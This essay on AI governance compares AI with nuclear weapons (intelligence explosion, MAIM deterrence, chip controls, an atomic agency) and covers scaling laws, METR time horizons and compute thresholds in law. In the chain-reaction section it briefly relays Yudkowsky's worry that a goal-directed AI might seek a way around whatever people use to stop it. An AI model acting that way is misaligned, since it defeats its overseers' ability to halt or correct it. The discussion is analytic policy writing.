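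The disclosure came with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing in general. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei also rejected the view of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This is a fair criticism of Grace's table, which holds the chance of disaster constant. It is also an argument for rules, which can change the odds for everyone who has to follow them.

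Talk of "pace" therefore keeps much of the race model, since it still implies a single frontier, with someone at the front and China as the rival. People who talk this way may continue to neglect other contests, such as who uses AI well in hospitals or factories. But they no longer assume that faster is always better, which makes room for waiting periods and inspections that the Action Plan would have counted as lost time.

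In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a full pause only if China verifiably joined it. A player in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt could accept that condition, but the two games would require different treaties. If AI carried little risk to its builder, each government would gain by cheating once the other had stopped, so the treaty would need penalties as well as inspections. If the risk were as high as 50%, as in the middle of Grace's table, neither government would want to cheat, and inspectors would only have to convince each that the other had stopped.

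## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

People who want to control the most dangerous kinds of AI often compare the technology with nuclear weapons, but they borrow different things. Some use the physics of a chain reaction to describe how AI might improve itself. Others borrow deterrence, the strategy of preventing an action by threatening to respond to it. Still others want to copy an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each comparison could hold or fail independently of the others. For example, an agency could usefully inspect data centres even if AI's self-improvement never resembles a chain reaction.

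### The chain reaction

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before.

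That number decides whether the process grows or dies out. To explain why, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. A pile that starts with $N_0$ neutrons will have, after $n$ generations,

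$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

| $k$ | Neutrons after 100 generations, for each one at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 2.3 (roughly the value in a nuclear explosion) | $1.5 \times 10^{36}$ |

A tiny change in the multiplication factor $k$ can therefore turn a process that fades away into one that grows without limit. The speed of growth depends as much on the length of a generation as on $k$. In Fermi's pile $k$ was 1.0006, so the neutrons took about 1,150 generations, or two minutes, to double. Doubling took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of the split atoms. Without the late neutrons $k$ was only 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without them, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second and multiplied a thousandfold in one second.

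Fermi understood how the chain reaction would behave before he started it. He had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out a little at a time, predicted when the reaction would become self-sustaining, and shut it down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands AI well enough to make a comparable prediction.

He described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain needs exponentially more computing power, and progress gradually stops. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth, giving people some chance to react. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system improves its own software or acquires more computers in far less time than it takes to build a chip factory. As evidence for an explosion, he argued that smarter human ancestors had not taken longer and longer to evolve. But evolution is very different from research in a company,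 so this is weak evidence about $k$ for AI.

Yudkowsky said he did not intend an argument by analogy, and he pointed out a difference that makes AI look more dangerous than the pile. An AI system with a goal might look for a way around whatever people use to stop it, while a uranium pile doesn't push an absorbing rod back out.

### What the chain reaction leaves out

A neutron in the fiftieth generation of a chain reaction splits atoms as well as one in the first. AI research might not work like this, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Suppose an AI system designs a successor that is 50% better, the successor designs one that is 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every system is better than the last, so $k$ is always above 1, yet no system reaches 2.4 times the level of the first. This can't happen under what the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality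 thesis", the assumption that a gain in a system's intelligence leads to an equal gain in the systems it can design.

Even in a bomb, $k$ doesn't stay constant. A hundred generations at $k = 2.3$ would produce far more neutrons than the bomb has atoms, but the bomb blows itself apart long before then.

The formula also has no term for computing power or the time that experiments take. An AI system that writes code instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run, and they compete for the same chips. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

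$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging make up only about a third of software engineers' work. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast.

People who expect an explosion also allow for such bottlenecks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes 10,000 copies of a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Together they could do the work of a million people, but the paper then considers an overall speed-up of only ten times. Both figures are illustrative. A tenfold speed-up would still squeeze a decade of progress into a year, leaving very little time to find and correct mistakes.

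By 2026 the question had become practical. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor. Anthropic's pace of development doubled in the year to November. AI speeding up AI research could explain this, but so could buying more chips and hiring more people. To estimate anything like $k$, researchers would need to know how much of the doubling came from AI, and whether the next doubling will take more or less time.

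Narayanan thinks announcements of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, will be hard to interpret. A company might mean that a program tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked, which software has done for years. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects early gains mainly in things that are easy to check, such as a model's speed. He also argues that self-improvement in a laboratory wouldn't quickly cure diseases, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but not in writing software or breaking into computers.

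### Mutual assured AI malfunction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a counterpart called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI.

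Hendrycks and his co-authors start with a country that is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the country loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other country. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Data centres are hard to protect, so a government should expect the sabotage to work and decide not to build superintelligence. They think the major powers are already in this position.

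"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly serious responses. A rival would begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. If these failed, it could bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. To keep this from turning into a war, the paper recommends that governments make the ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. It also recommends that they agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long.

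Nuclear deterrence, however, threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a project succeeds, based on its own estimate of how close the project is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls this problem "threshold observability" and lists it as a limit of the nuclear analogy, although it finds much of value in Cold War deterrence debates.

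Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and is trying to build superintelligence in one of them. Suppose also that a rival's spies have a 90% chance of recognising that one and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, the rival will suspect about six data centres, about five of which will be running ordinary services. If it attacks them all, the other country may take the attacks for the start of a war.

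Governments' attempts to stop one another from getting the bomb are a closer precedent than mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. But the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet set Iran back without ending its programme. Neither case suggests that rivals will reliably stop a government from building a weapon.

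*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. The paper still considers deterrence promising, because each side in a race speeds up in response to the other, while mutual threats of sabotage would slow both down. It also warns that if developers learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could stop them, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

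Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in part that the standoff should be temporary and should give governments a reason to accept inspections. This makes the proposal more plausible but dependent on verification. They dismiss a treaty to halt AI development as unenforceable, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Threats of sabotage would provide a way to enforce such a treaty, but they wouldn't help either side find out what the other was doing.

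### Chips as uranium

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make, so governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling these materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends controlling advanced AI chips the same way, by licensing sales, tracking each chip and checking that obsolete ones are destroyed.

Chips are a good target for controls because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

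Chips that have already been sold are harder to find. Large data centres are easy to see from space, but smaller ones look like other buildings. The table lists facility sizes in H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) and applies to facilities that nobody is hiding.

| Size | Approximate power | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for such a small building |
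| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

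The comparison between computing power and uranium becomes less accurate over time. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, whereas AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. If the requirement halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 800 in seven years, few enough to hide. Trained models are also easy to copy. Someone who steals uranium has to move a heavy metal, and its owner will notice the loss, but a thief can copy a model's file and leave the original in place.

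Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor go further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), saying that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. This overstates the case, because almost nobody can train a leading model without chips from a handful of factories. But they are right that the chip bottleneck does little to keep a capability scarce once someone has developed it. They estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Chip controls can therefore affect who gets a dangerous capability first, but probably can't keep everyone else from getting it later.

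### An atomic agency for AI

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and others have called for an international AI regulator on the scale of the IAEA. It calls the comparison "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology, and warns that people may expect too much from attempts to stop models from spreading and focus too much on weapons and too little on economic uses.

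AI is also harder to inspect because the same chips have many uses. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre still doesn't know whether they are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the computations, which may contain trade secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could do this inspection and report only whether the data centre had complied. That might protect trade secrets, but both sides would have to trust the AI inspector.

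The political conditions also differ. The IAEA deals with governments, while private companies lead AI development. The bombing of Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even with these advantages.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have gone much further than the IAEA by giving an international body control over raw materials and the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The two superpowers later worked together on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, they formed a tacit partnership because they expected a wave of new nuclear states. This suggests that an AI treaty has a better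 chance if it limits third parties than if it locks in one rival's lead over the other.

The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, appeals to people who want the government to reach superintelligence first. A US congressional commission on China has recommended a similar project for AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed. Soviet spies also obtained key information from the original project. A developer who plans to build powerful AI in secret, then pause to make it safe, may find that rivals are only months behind.

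The Manhattan Project offers a good example of caution. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. The paper warns that countries in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more. AI developers have no physical theory from which to calculate the risk of their systems.

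### A review of 43 nuclear comparisons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI. The works cover the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz thinks that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook three uses of the comparison that don't require the two to be very similar.

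Nuclear history can provide concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a conflict precisely. People can also learn what to avoid from approaches that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. The history can also make ambitious ideas respectable, because powerful governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the world's most destructive weapon. Hatz found the most optimism in the studies of domestic regulation. Many of these draw on nuclear power, where companies must show that a plant is safe before running it, and combine its lessons with those from aviation and medicine.

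The review also identifies misleading comparisons. Most of the scholars it covers reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI isn't a specific weapon, though they accept it for military uses. Most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations, and many argue against copying any single institution. Researchers in several studies prefer to control chips because software is so hard to monitor. In one of these studies, Mauricio Baker argues that governments could make the verification problems as manageable as those they have already handled for nuclear weapons, if they start preparing early.

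Hatz makes a strong case for drawing warnings from the nuclear comparison, since a difference between the two technologies can be the lesson. Her case for borrowing concepts is weaker. Someone who applies "deterrence" to AI may also assume that rivals can see each other's progress, as MAIM requires, and this may be false. Her selection method probably favoured the analogy, because she included only works that make recommendations for AI and engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory. This leaves out people who thought the comparison too poor to pursue.

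### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead call AI "normal" to mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, predicted that many readers would misinterpret the label, and Narayanan has since had to explain that he doesn't mean AI is like a toothbrush.

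Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the difference between inventing a method and using it. After an invention, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

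They think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, because a country with unsafe power stations mostly harms itself. This is only partly true, since fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread across much of Europe. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer people who worry mainly about weapons.

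Kapoor and Narayanan base their policy on these assumptions. They oppose "nonproliferation" (keeping powerful AI in few hands) because it concentrates power and fails badly if a model leaks. They prefer "resilience" (strengthening whatever an attacker might target). For example, attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws, but defenders used the same tools to repair their own systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that power grids and water systems often go years without repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and want governments to pay for improvements.

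The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. In May, Thompson (2026) agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI had been slow to affect jobs, noting that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Narayanan's team also found that AI agents had become far more accurate over about two years, but only five or ten percentage points more reliable, where reliability includes giving consistent results and recognising their own mistakes. This helps explain why companies have been slow to give AI agents important work.

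Progress in AI's abilities fits their view less well. Narayanan said in July that AI seemed nowhere near the kind of creativity behind great scientific discoveries, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Thompson disagrees with them mainly on this point and thinks the danger justifies extraordinary government action.

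They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is difficult to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm. An AI system that raises more money for charity than a professional fundraiser is clearly persuasive, but many people are happy to give, so its success doesn't show that it can persuade people to act against their own interests.

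*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still prove unlike earlier technologies. Economic statistics can't settle this, because a growth process with $k$ slightly above 1 looks modest for a long time. In his talk, Narayanan accepted that his framework holds only until some "discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The best early test of his view may therefore come from AI companies, which can measure how much each new model shortens the work on the next one.

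## Scaling curves and the compute thresholds written into law

The European Union and California identify the most powerful AI models by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them, and apply extra rules above a fixed number. This approach relies on experiments that found a regular relationship between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws, although they found them by fitting curves to data, as economists did with the gravity formula for trade. The chip industry already had a "law" of this kind, Moore's law, which held partly because engineers planned around it.

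### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking a chip from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

No law of physics required chips to keep improving, and companies would have stopped paying to improve them if the market had collapsed. *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody's essay in IEEE Spectrum for the law's fiftieth anniversary, compares two explanations of the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it was inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up or slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks it was more like an act of Congress, which the industry's leading institutions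 "legislated" because it helped them coordinate.

Mody explains that chip companies needed shared targets because chipmaking takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the machines and materials for each. A company developing a new light-sensitive coating has to start years before anyone makes the chips that will need it, without knowing exactly what other suppliers are doing. If everyone expects the number of components to double by a certain date, each company knows what its own product must be able to do by then. The industry later wrote these targets into an international roadmap that covered almost every part of manufacturing. Executives felt they had to keep up because they believed their suppliers and competitors would.

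Physics still mattered, since no timetable could have made car engines shrink by half every two years. But the properties of silicon didn't determine the dates. The industry published its last international roadmap under that name in 2016, when each further step had become much harder and more expensive. Mody borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of economics, "an engine, not a camera", and applies it to Moore's law.

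An AI scaling law describes how much a model improves for a given amount of computation, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Moore's law, by contrast, predicts what engineers will have achieved by a certain date, so their efforts can make it come true. Companies that trust a scaling curve will still buy more computation, and so move along it faster.

### The Chinchilla formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers that developers adjust during training. Its loss measures prediction error and is the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

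Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a larger model and more training text. Working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

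$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The floor of 1.69 comes from the unpredictability of text itself, since many different words could follow "she opened the". The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training on too little text.

To test their conclusions, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with ten times as much computation could increase both by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, which would lower the loss to 1.86.

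| Computation | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Loss | Loss with constants re-estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times as much | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 14% on average (the geometric mean). Ten times the computation raises that to about 15.5%, and a model at the floor would reach about 18%. Each tenfold increase requires ten times as much added computation as the one before and raises the probability less.

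DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much computation as Chinchilla but divided it differently, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Its extra size reduces the second term to 0.052, but its smaller amount of training text raises the third to 0.251. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests despite being a quarter of the size.

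Developers had used an earlier scaling curve to choose the size of models like Gopher. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Three of the largest models of the next two years, from three different companies, had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later work that traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of their count. Companies therefore spent heavily on oversized models partly because of this omission.

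The Chinchilla formula had mistakes of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the published constants fitted these points badly. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the predictions worse. The original team had also reported a margin of error so small that they would have needed more than 600,000 experiments to justify it, when they had probably run fewer than 500. With slightly rounded constants, the corrected formula is

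$$L(N, D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The practical advice still holds. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The 2025 robustness study also confirmed that size and text should grow together. But the correction raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which matters to anyone using the formula to judge how much improvement is left. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the floor under the original constants, but only 0.16 above it under the corrected ones.

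### From prediction error to abilities

People care more about what a language model can do than about its loss. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that enthusiasts for scaling often treat as one. The first is that loss keeps falling as a power law in compute, which researchers can test because the curve could flatten. The second is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute the second claim as it stands, because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when.

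Some sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will answer about 0.1% of the questions correctly. At 80% per digit it answers 11% correctly, and at 99% it answers 90%. As the model steadily improves, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct digit would remove the jump from the scores, but the jump still matters to an accountant who needs the whole total to be right.

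Researchers have since found a partial way to forecast abilities. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a method with two steps. The researcher predicts the loss from the scaling law, then converts it into accuracy on a particular test with an S-shaped curve. In a simplified form this is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(L_0 - L)}}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. If $L_0$ is 1.86 and $b$ is 50, accuracy is 2% at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, 50% with ten times the computation and 92% with a hundred times. A small fall in loss can therefore take a model from useless to reliable on one kind of task.

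To estimate $L_0$, however, researchers need results from models that can already do some of the task. The method works best for familiar tests and can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test, such as breaking into computers in a new way. Ellis-Mohr et al. also cite cases in which a model's loss kept improving while its performance on tasks levelled off or got worse.

Loss is also an average over whatever text the researchers chose. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) argues that such a measure may not match what different groups of people mean by a good model. Accuracy at predicting the next word is a poor guide to whether a reader understood an answer. As more people use a model, they include more groups whose needs and values the researchers didn't consider when they chose the measure. When many languages share a model's limited capacity, the model tends to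 do worse in those with little training text.

An average could hide this. Suppose 95% of a test text is in widely used languages and 5% is in rare ones. A larger dataset lowers the loss on the widely used languages from 1.90 to 1.80 but raises it on the rare ones from 3.00 to 3.20. The average still falls, from about 1.96 to 1.87, so a researcher who looks only at the curve will report an improvement.

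Diaz and Madaio also suggested that models might not keep improving as datasets grew, "at least not for all people". The general doubt about progress hasn't held up well. When their paper was published, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person less than an hour. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Who benefits is still an open question, because success at software tasks doesn't show how well a model serves someone who speaks a rare language.

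A model's loss also doesn't depend on how people use it. A program that finds flaws in software has the same loss whether its user repairs the flaws or sells them to criminals. Regulators care a great deal about that difference, but the formula has no term for it.

### METR's time-horizon curve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to measure ability more directly. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and record or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each. They then try an AI model on the same tasks. In general, the model is less likely to succeed if the task takes a person longer, so METR fits a curve that can be written as

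$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand the model a week's work and expect to get it back finished. If $b$ is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks, and on 95% of tasks that take about two hours.

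The horizon has grown faster than METR's own staff expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its tests contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do.

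METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If that continued, the horizon would reach about ten working weeks in late 2027 and two working years in late 2028.

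METR plots its curve against time, as Moore did, so the trend depends on companies continuing to spend money and find improvements. The curve doesn't show how much each contributed. A slower year might mean that the methods were reaching a limit, or only that investors had become cautious.

A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, longer tasks got steadily harder, so this finding is no reason to dismiss the recent growth.

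The tasks are a more serious limitation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research question was worth asking.

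Trials on ordinary work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's curve with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

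Naam's title goes too far. He compared the companies' figures with estimates people had derived from a different index, so the gap comes from the extrapolation as well as METR's tests. Work inside a company also involves unfamiliar code, vague instructions and colleagues who have to approve changes. METR's curve is good evidence that AI is improving very quickly at long tasks with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about when AI could do a researcher's whole job, and no evidence about who would gain or lose if it did.

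### Six operations per parameter per token

Lawmakers who want a threshold need a number that developers can calculate and regulators can understand. Training computation has the advantage of a simple rule. For each token, a computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about

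$$C \approx 6ND$$

For Chinchilla this gives $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, so this model is well over it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold.

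European regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, at $10^{26}$ operations, and required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only $10^{23}$. The drafters evidently recognised that a small model could be dangerous if it learned certain subjects. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take less than 12 days to reach $10^{26}$. President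 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California then put the order's threshold into state law. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue is a second proxy, which spares small companies some of the work, but low revenue doesn't make a company's models safer.

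| Rule | Line (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| US executive order | $10^{26}$ | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Publish information about models, report critical incidents, and for large companies publish a risk plan | Took effect January 2026 |

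The scaling curve is smooth and doesn't change at these lines. By the original Chinchilla formula, the model just under the EU's $10^{25}$ line would have a loss of 1.85, and Meta's model, with four times the computation, would have a loss of 1.82. The exact figures are uncertain because both models are well outside the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Lawmakers had to put the lines somewhere and chose round numbers.

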